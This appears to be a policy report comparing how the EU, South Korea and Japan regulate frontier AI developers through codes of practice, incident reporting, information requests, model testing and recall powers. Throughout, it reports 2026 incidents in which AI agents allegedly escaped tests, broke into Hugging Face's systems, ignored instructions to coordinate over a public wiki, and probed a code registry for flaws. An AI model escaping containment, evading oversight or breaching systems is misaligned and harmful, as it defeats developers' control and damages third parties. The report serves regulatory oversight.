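A signature on the EU Code is weak evidence that a company is careful. The legal duties apply whether or not a company signs, signing brings practical benefits, and a signatory can leave at any time. Companies that already had safety frameworks could sign without changing much. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code in full about a year before they disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Refusing to sign is also weak evidence of carelessness, since Meta had published its own framework for frontier risks five months before it rejected the Code.

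Signatories send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports, so officials can compare a release with the limits the company set beforehand. Meta has not signed, so the Office has to ask it for equivalent evidence and may receive it in a form that is hard to compare with other companies' reports.

xAI's partial signature is informative for the same reason. For catastrophic risk, the Safety and Security chapter is the one that matters, and xAI has agreed to all of it. On that subject it has accepted as much as Anthropic or Google, despite its complaints about the rest.

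A Hiroshima report shows less, because a company can describe what it already does and change nothing, and the OECD does not check whether the description is true. The *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants reported several internal benefits from the exercise. That is plausible, because answering detailed questions can reveal that nobody in a company is responsible for a particular risk. But the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the ministry reporting it is part of the government that started the process.

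The reports are still useful because they are public. A researcher can compare OpenAI's answers from April 2025 with those from October 2026 and ask about anything that has disappeared. Journalists and investors can also compare a company's answers with its conduct after an incident. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have filed no reports, so these comparisons are not possible for them.

Naming a Korean representative gives MSIT someone to contact, but it is almost no evidence of safety. Although the requirement is modest, only one of the foreign developers in the table had met it by August 2026.

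## Reporting serious incidents

Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU clearly requires a frontier developer to report individual incidents to a regulator. The duty applies mainly to incidents that have caused serious harm, although the Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches. South Korea requires developers to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but its Act doesn't clearly require them to report each one. Japan has no such duty. OpenAI's three known incidents of mid-2026 were the first real cases under the EU rule, and the company formally reported one, possibly two, of them.

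### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of GPAI models with systemic risk must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", though the Act doesn't set a deadline in days. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The report must cover the incident and possible measures to correct it.

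Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly wide. If an engineer damages a power station by following a model's wrong instructions, the model has indirectly led to the damage.

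The definition in Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines therefore apply the same four harms to incidents involving a GPAI model. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The Commission reasons that such breaches may bear on the provider's other duties to mitigate systemic risk and keep the model secure.

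This addition matters a great deal for frontier models, because a model can break into a company's network without killing anyone or destroying anything. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Deadlines and content under the Code

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines that define "without undue delay" for companies that sign its safety chapter. Each deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and allows for exceptional circumstances.

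| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

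The reporting deadline applies whether a company has proof that its model caused the harm or only suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood".

The initial report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. Later reports add any patterns in the company's monitoring data that seem connected to the incident, and an analysis of the root cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know.

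Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that someone used its model to break into a hospital's network. The initial report is due by 6 March. If the signatory learns on 4 March that a patient died as a result, it has until 14 March to report the death. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, so the first is due by 3 April. If it finishes its corrective measures on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June.

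These deadlines are short compared with the time developers have taken to report incidents elsewhere. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it handled the case.

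Because the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, a company that looks less carefully for incidents might have fewer to report. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers and other outsiders how to report incidents to them. They keep their records for at least five years.

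The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Providers submit reports through a confidential platform called EU SEND. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that the Commission does not view a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage companies to file, although the principle does not stop the Commission from investigating what a report reveals.

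In the EU, the company investigates its own serious incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from GovAI, which researches AI governance, points out that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation. OpenAI allowed one after the Hugging Face breach, but it could have refused.

The Code's glossary is also a weakness, because it says the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. A signatory could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach that caused none of the four harms in Article 3(49) is not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline never applied. The Commission would cite its guidelines in response. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

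### Near misses

A definition based on harm makes reporting depend partly on luck. For example, two models might escape from their tests and reach a water company's controls. One contaminates the water supply, while an engineer notices the other and disconnects it in time. The two developers made the same mistake, but only the first case is clearly a serious incident. The second is reportable only under the Commission's wider interpretation, if at all.

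The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It calls for data on near misses when they seem connected to an actual serious incident, but it sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself. The AI Office may still learn of one through an update to a company's model report, but the company judges whether the event was serious enough to need an update.

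EU aviation law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, including near-collisions, within 72 hours. Investigators can then correct a fault before it kills anyone. The case for requiring such reports is in one respect stronger for frontier models, because their worst accidents might be too large to learn from afterwards.

One reasonable argument for the narrower rule is that models often misbehave in small ways and the AI Office has few staff, so a duty to report every oddity would make the important cases harder to find. Companies might also run fewer tests if they had to report every strange result.

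Anthropic's experience suggests that a rule could cover incidents that cause no harm without producing too many reports. A duty to report every break-in by a model would have produced only three reports from the more than 141,000 evaluation runs the company reviewed. The rule could define incidents by what the model did, such as entering a system without permission or evading its developer's controls, and exclude ordinary errors.

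### How the rules for high-risk systems differ

The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment products. Article 73, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the provider of such a system to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, rather than to the AI Office.

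Article 73 sets a general statutory deadline of 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a breach that affects people across several member states. The Code applies most of these deadlines to frontier models and adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. A frontier developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

On 26 September 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). The duty is meant, among other things, to warn authorities early, hold providers accountable and prompt timely corrections. The draft expressly excludes the duty under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025), so frontier developers can use its reasoning about the definition the two duties share, but can't treat it as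 guidance on their own duty.

One event could require reports under both articles. If a company builds a high-risk medical product on a frontier model and a patient dies because of a model error, the product's provider reports to the national authority and the model's provider reports to the AI Office. The model's provider may not know about the death until the product's provider tells it, so the Code's requirement to offer customers a reporting channel is useful.

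### The first EU cases

Two other OpenAI incidents happened before the Hugging Face breach but became public after it. In May 2026, thousands of the company's agents used a German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, allegedly ignoring their instructions. In the same month, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
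|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents use the Graz wiki and RubyGems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent broke into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 2 August | Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 4 September | A published report describes the wiki incident |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the wiki incident |
| 7 September | Commission says it has received an incident report from OpenAI |
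| 11 September | Independent researchers publish their account of RubyGems |
| 18 September | Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to GovAI and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. But Benifei, the European Parliament's negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai on 13 August.

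Both accounts can be true. The accounts of OpenAI's filing give no date, so it may have arrived after the announcement of 21 July and still been on time. The Code gave OpenAI until 26 July to file if it realised only on 21 July that its models were responsible, but only until 21 July if it had known since Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. Also, as a member of parliament, Benifei would not normally see a confidential report to the AI Office.

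The complaint therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke the rule, but it does expose a limit of the rule, which lets a company announce a breach publicly before it has to tell the regulator. The warnings that OpenAI staff received in May and June would have started the Code's reporting period only if they had revealed the models' part in a serious incident, and escaping from a test is not by itself on the Code's list of serious incidents.

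Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, answering questions about the incident, said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Cornelißen writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission confirmed to Reuters that the report concerned the wiki. But eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

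Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report the wiki when it should have. Cornelißen traces the report to a specific confirmation by the Commission, so OpenAI probably did file one, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen adds that, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If the incident was serious enough to require a report, one filed in early September would be hard to describe as "without undue delay".

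A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. The independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

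All three incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, but a company that should have reported one may still face enforcement. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, and the Commission said in its guidelines that it would take action against providers that were "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. A company whose report was due in May and still missing in August would still be failing to comply.

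The AI Office may also ask for more information after a company files a report. It found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Because the disclosures are described as voluntary, it is unclear whether Anthropic ever filed a formal report on its own three incidents. Regnier had already warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe the planned measures precisely.

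### Whether OpenAI had to report

In October 2026, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argued in Lawfare, an American legal publication, that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the more doubtful view that the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property.

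The two views are closer than they seem. The wording of Article 3(49) alone provides only a weak case for reporting the breach. OpenAI would have had to report it if the cost to Hugging Face amounted to serious harm to property, or if the models had exposed personal data in violation of EU privacy law. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by escaped agents exposed no personal data.

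The case is much stronger under the Commission's guidelines. The models broke into another company's infrastructure and compromised some of OpenAI's own, so the event was a cybersecurity breach related to both the models and their provider's systems. OpenAI had also signed the Code, which sets a separate deadline for reporting cyberattacks. A court might still decide that legislators meant their list of four kinds of harm to be exhaustive. The Commission's reading is probably better, since the AI Office can hardly supervise the duty to keep a model secure if providers don't have to report serious security failures. All of this assumes that the Act covers these models despite its exemption for testing.

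The wiki incident is much harder to fit into the rules. Writing messages on a publicly editable website may be a nuisance but not a break-in, and the agents are not known to have stolen or destroyed anything of value. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also places the incident below the Act's threshold. If that is right, OpenAI's report was more than the law required.

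For anyone concerned about loss of control, though, the wiki may matter as much as the Hugging Face breach. Thousands of agents allegedly ignored their instructions and communicated through a channel their developer had not given them. The Code requires signatories to assess this kind of behaviour before releasing a model, but the reporting rule does not clearly cover it when it happens.

Whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident depends on what the agents did, which is disputed. If they only downloaded public information, OpenAI had nothing to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the incident was a near miss. If they succeeded, it could have been a serious cybersecurity breach, because many programs automatically include code from the registry and a compromised package can spread to all of them. The Code's rule about reasonable suspicion helps only a little, because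 it applies when a breach has occurred and the company suspects that its model was involved. Here it is unclear whether there was a breach.

Bastians and Herbosch's warning about future incidents therefore already applies to two past ones. OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what its agents did, and it was the first to decide whether that evidence showed a serious incident. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty fairly narrowly. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

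### South Korea's duty to monitor and respond

Korean law requires developers of high-performance AI to monitor safety incidents, respond to them and send MSIT the results, but Article 32 doesn't define a safety incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Read literally, the article lets a developer handle an incident on its own and describe it in its next submission.

MSIT's guidelines come closer to a reporting duty. Under them, a developer should file again within one month of discovering a new risk, and a serious incident will often reveal one. Since no harm is required, the guidelines could also cover near misses. For example, if an agent tried and failed to attack a software registry, the developer would have learned something new about what the agent tends to do.

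Korea's guidance is broader than the EU's definition on this point, but it allows slower reporting and is not binding. A developer that had already listed cyberattacks among its system's risks could say that the incident revealed nothing new.

The draft safety notice of August 2026 seems to go further. BSA complains that companies might have to report every risk that materialises, which implies that the draft would require reports on individual incidents and set a lower threshold than the EU does. If MSIT accepted BSA's proposal to limit "safety incident" to concrete harms, Korea's reporting duty would be clearer but, like the EU's, would not cover near misses.

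MSIT might hear about an attack from the victim first. A separate Korean law on information networks requires online services that suffer a cyber intrusion to report it to MSIT or the Korea Internet & Security Agency within 24 hours. This duty applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, but the victim may not know which it was and can't explain why a model behaved as it did.

### Japan's inquiries and voluntary channels

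Japan's AI Promotion Act doesn't require developers to report incidents. The government can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and businesses must cooperate with government measures. But the government must first hear about a case from someone, such as a victim, a journalist or the company itself.

Under the Hiroshima code of conduct, developers of advanced AI should work towards reporting incidents and sharing information with governments, other companies and researchers. The code sets no reporting threshold or deadline and designates no recipient for reports. Companies answer the incident questions in the OECD's questionnaire by describing their general practice, so the answers show whether a developer has a process for handling incidents but do not describe particular incidents.

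Japan's privacy law would cover some incidents. A company that leaks personal data has to notify the privacy regulator promptly, which in practice means within about three to five days for serious leaks. A hospital could have to report an agent that broke into its records, but the law would not require a report if an agent took over a wiki or tried and failed to attack a software registry.

### Seoul and Tokyo after the OpenAI incidents

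There is no public evidence that OpenAI reported any of its three incidents to the Korean or Japanese government, or that either government asked it to. The Korean government knew about the problem, since the footnote in the rationale for its August ethics principles is about a model that behaved this way.

Several things made a Korean filing unlikely. The notice was still a draft, MSIT was generally deferring investigations during the grace period, and in early August OpenAI had not finished appointing the representative who would submit its safety results. OpenAI could also have argued that its models did not meet all three criteria for high-performance AI, or that an American test that led to a break-in at Hugging Face had not affected the Korean market or Korean users. Japan's government faced none of these obstacles and could have asked OpenAI for an explanation, but the company would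 have faced no penalty for refusing.

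## Government demands for information and model testing

The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a frontier model and test the model. South Korea's MSIT can demand documents and send inspectors, but only when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. Japan's government can only ask developers to cooperate. None of the three can make a developer submit a model for official testing before release.

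### Documents, tests and approval before release

These powers give a government different kinds of evidence. Documents show what a company found and how it reasoned, but a company that never looked for a dangerous ability will have no document about it. Officials with access to the model can look for that ability themselves. A duty to pass an official test before release would also let officials decide when the model reaches the public.

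| Power | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, without suspecting a breach | Yes, after a suspected breach or a complaint | No, the government can only ask |
| Test a model | Yes, on either of two grounds | No express power | Only by agreement |
| Require official testing before release | No | No | No |
| Can the developer refuse? | Not without risking a large fine | Not lawfully, but the Act sets no fine for refusing documents | Yes |

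Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as certain medical software, a company will have to show, sometimes to an independent body, that the system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. These rules have been postponed and will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act has no equivalent requirement for GPAI models. The Article 52 notification and the Code's model report give the Commission information about a model, but neither is an application for permission.

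Korea's AI Basic Act encourages companies to have their AI certified but doesn't require certification before release. China, by contrast, requires companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them before launch.

### Information requests under Article 91

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask providers for the documents they must keep under the Act, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for false answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

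Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter already send the Office their frameworks and model reports, so Article 91 is mainly useful to the Office for requesting information those documents leave out. It matters more for Meta and the Chinese developers, which have not agreed to send anything.

A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen). Article 101 sets this maximum for all breaches by GPAI providers. Christoph gives the maximum as 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers companies that mislead national authorities. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million rather than €200 million.

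The Commission seems to start gently. Mätzler reports that it titled its first requests "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company may decline to answer, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Under that law, if the company doesn't reply, the Commission can issue a formal decision that requires it to provide the information. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can then fine the company. The wording of Article 101 doesn't clearly require a second request before a fine.

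A company may still have grounds to refuse part of a demand. In competition cases, the EU's courts have ruled that the Commission can make a company hand over existing documents and answer factual questions but can't force it to admit that it broke the law. A court would probably apply the same principle to demands for information about AI models. OpenAI, for example, could then be required to supply its test logs but not to agree that its risk assessment was inadequate.

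### Evaluations under Article 92

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the documents it obtained were insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The words "in particular" mean the Office can investigate without an alert, though Christoph treats one as a condition. The Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation.

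Article 90 allows the panel to issue such an alert, called a "qualified alert", when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. This gives independent scientists a formal way to raise a concern, although they will often depend on published information or on what the Commission obtains for them. No qualified alert is publicly known so far.

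To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do the testing. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that refuses documents.

Access to source code would reveal fairly little about a frontier model's abilities, even though it sounds like the most intrusive of these powers. The code describes how to build and run the network, but the model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, so an expert could read all of the code without learning whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

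Testing through an ordinary API has limits too. Filters may block the model's most dangerous answers, and the company may be able to see what the testers ask. To find out what the model can do, testers need a version with few safeguards and perhaps permission to fine-tune it. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover both, but a company could argue that the Commission doesn't need that much access or that granting it would put the weights at risk.

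The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 92 yet. A spokesperson said in early December 2026 that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Commission can test an unreleased model

Article 92 doesn't expressly state whether the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. The Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (张, 2026) argues that the Act has a structural gap because its definitions make a provider's duties depend on placing the model on the market. If those definitions exclude unreleased models, the Commission has no provider from whom it can request access or whose compliance it can check.

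The Commission's case is strongest for a model that a company is still training but plans to sell. The company may have to notify the Commission months before training ends, and the Commission holds that the systemic-risk duties begin with the large pre-training run. It would be odd if the Act made a company report an unfinished model but kept the Commission from examining it. The duty to mitigate risks from a model's development would also be hard to enforce if nobody could examine the model until development ended. The company could reply that early notification only helps the Commission prepare, but that argument seems weaker.

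Which rules apply to a model that the company intends to keep in-house depends on whether internal use counts as placing it on the market. If it doesn't, Article 92 almost certainly doesn't apply either.

Even where the Commission has the power to demand information and test a model, finding time to do so before release is a practical problem. If a developer notifies the Commission of a model three months before training ends and releases it one month afterwards, the Office has four months to request documents, read them, consult the Board, arrange access and run its tests. The Office was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about eight weeks after it asked for them.

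The Commission can demand documents about unreleased models more easily than it can test them. Once a provider has a model on the market, the Commission can request any information it needs to check that the provider is meeting its duties for that model. This arguably includes how the provider contains its research prototypes, especially if it tests them alongside released models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission may learn about a model from documents long before it could test it.

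### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

One set of requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

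Sources disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. 张 lists both, along with Google. Virkkunen named no companies, but said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests and that others had not because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact with the Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one.

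The two companies were probably not sent a safety request in August. The Commission said it was in close contact with both, and Constantin reports that they had supplied documents voluntarily before the Office sent them formal requests. Some accounts apply the figure of "more than 30" to all the requests, while Euractiv applies it only to those about copyright. Far fewer companies make models advanced enough for the safety questions.

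### The later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, is dated 9 October, the day Virkkunen held a special meeting with the Scientific Panel.

The panel contributed its own questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The Commission asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November report that the Commission had requested additional information, so there may have been two rounds of requests.

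Asking about every breach is more useful than asking only about the famous ones, because it does not let the company decide whether a particular escape was serious, as the incident-reporting rule does. Such a request would cover the kind of event OpenAI staff noticed in May and June, before the Hugging Face breach. It would also address loss of control directly, without the Commission having to show that anyone was harmed.

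The Commission must still rely on companies to answer truthfully. It can fine a company for a misleading answer only if it discovers that the answer was misleading. According to Mätzler, the Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complainants and companies that build on other developers' models, who could supply evidence beyond the official reply. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and evaluation results. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations.

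On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research.

### ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The first known hands-on testing of these companies' latest models by an EU body took place outside the AI Act. On 10 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Cornelißen and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) both report that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

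ENISA advises governments and helps them prepare for cyberattacks. It doesn't supervise AI developers, and it negotiated its access with no Article 92 request. A developer could have refused without breaking the AI Act. No findings from the tests are publicly known.

The negotiations over Mythos 5 took five months by BDM's count, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months before granting it. Both figures are consistent with talks that began in April and led to a promise in June. By then Anthropic had already given the model to a limited number of approved organisations, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). When ENISA gained access, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use. Abdullahi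 (2026), in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, also notes that the access did not cover Anthropic's newest model.

A test of the older version can still show European governments what kinds of attack to expect and which software to repair first. But it can't show whether the newer version has gained a dangerous ability, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

### Inspection and testing in South Korea

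Article 40 of Korea's AI Basic Act lets MSIT order a company to submit materials, or have officials investigate, when the ministry discovers or suspects a breach of certain duties, including the frontier safety duty in Article 32. The ministry can also use these powers when it receives a report or complaint about a breach. Officials may enter the company's offices and examine its books, documents and other items.

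Article 32 already requires developers to submit their safety results to MSIT, so the Article 40 inspection power matters when a developer files nothing or the filing looks wrong. However, a developer that concludes its system doesn't meet Korea's three criteria has no reason to file, and MSIT may have little basis for suspicion. The Commission avoids this problem because it can routinely send questions to any GPAI provider.

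The power to enter offices is strong against a Korean company such as LG but less useful against OpenAI or Google, whose models and research records are mostly abroad. For those companies, MSIT would have to rely on written demands, probably made through their Korean representatives, and on their willingness to send records from headquarters.

The Korean Act also has no provision like Article 92 for access to a model. MSIT might argue that a model is one of the "items" its officials can examine, but the wording suits examining papers and equipment on the premises much better than testing a model on a server in another country. An official who found a risk assessment unconvincing could ask for more documents but would have no clear right to test the model.

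A company that refuses to hand over documents breaks the law, but the Act sets no fine for refusing. It does allow fines for disobeying a corrective order, which MSIT can issue only after finding a breach. The ministry could therefore need the withheld documents to prove the breach before it can issue an order and penalize a company for disobeying it. Korea's privacy law avoids this problem by allowing fines for companies that withhold materials from the privacy regulator. The grace period also limits MSIT's investigations for now.

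The Korea AISI can't fill the gap because Article 12 gives it no right to obtain a model, so a developer can refuse to provide one. The institute's tasks under that article are to analyse safety risks, study policy, develop evaluation methods and standards, cooperate internationally and support the safety work that Article 32 requires.

The institute's known tests involve willing companies or open models. In December 2025 MSIT announced South Korea's first safety evaluation of an AI model, in which the institute and a Korean technology association examined Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 with the company's help. They rated it at least as safe as similarly sized models from Meta and Mistral. Because Kanana Essence is small, the institute gained practice but learned little about frontier risks.

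### Investigation and guidance in Japan

Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and study how to respond. The government can use this work to give companies guidance and advice, but the article gives it no power to seize documents, enter premises or require access to a model. Companies have a duty to cooperate under the Act, but it sets no penalty for refusing to answer a question or provide a model.

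The article also mainly covers harm that has already happened. The government could study a break-in by an AI agent if the break-in infringed someone's rights. It could also ask a developer about a dangerous ability found in testing, because its task of collecting information on AI is broad, but the developer could withhold the results.

In January 2026 Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister responsible for AI, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards after users of the Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. Anyone could see that problem, but public pressure works less well when only the developer knows about a danger.

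Other Japanese laws give regulators stronger powers over particular subjects. For example, the privacy regulator can inspect companies that handle personal data and demand reports from them. It could ask what personal data a developer used for training, but it couldn't use these powers to test whether a model can attack a power grid.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) tests models by agreement. Much of its work is developing methods for others to use, such as the guides to evaluation and red teaming in its factsheet. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on methods for evaluating AI. Such a memorandum makes it easier to ask for a model but doesn't normally oblige the company to provide one.

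J-AISI and the Korea AISI have also tested models together. In 2025 an international network of safety institutes published the results of a joint test of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean. The models' safeguards were, on average, slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The institutes could download both models, so they didn't need the developers' consent. Neither J-AISI nor the Korea AISI is publicly known to have tested an unreleased American frontier model.

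### Whether voluntary access comes earlier

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it gives governments access to models sooner than legal powers do. The best evidence comes from the United States and Britain. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. Neither institute had a legal right to do so, and the European Commission, which has legal powers, has not publicly carried out comparable tests.

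A developer can voluntarily show an unfinished model to a body that can't fine the company, get expert advice and fix the faults. It will be more careful with a regulator that might use the test results against it. Voluntary access also avoids arguments about whether a model is on the market. Neither J-AISI nor the Korea AISI is an enforcement body, so both could benefit.

But ENISA can't fine developers under the AI Act either, and it waited months to test a model that other organisations already had. The British and American institutes had a working relationship with the developers, and probably expertise that the developers wanted. A government without these may get access late or not at all. The company also chooses which version to share and how long the testers can have it, and it can end the arrangement if the results become inconvenient.

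The timing of ENISA's access doesn't show whether legal powers help such negotiations. ENISA gained access less than six weeks after the Commission gained the right to demand access to models, which may have made Anthropic more willing to conclude the talks. But Anthropic had promised the access before then, so the new powers can't explain the promise.

Voluntary access is therefore likely to come earlier when a developer wants its model tested. It offers little protection against a developer that doesn't, such as a company that suspects its model is dangerous and is racing a competitor to release it. The Commission could demand access to that model, though perhaps only after release. MSIT could demand the company's documents if it had grounds for suspicion. The Japanese government would have to persuade the company to cooperate.

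## Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Commission can order a developer to take a frontier model off the EU market, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for refusing. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) can order a company to stop or correct a breach of the AI Basic Act, but this power probably doesn't include shutting down a service. The maximum fine for disobeying is about $20,000. Japan's AI Promotion Act only allows the government to give guidance and advice. No government can recover a model's weights once people around the world have downloaded them.

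### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

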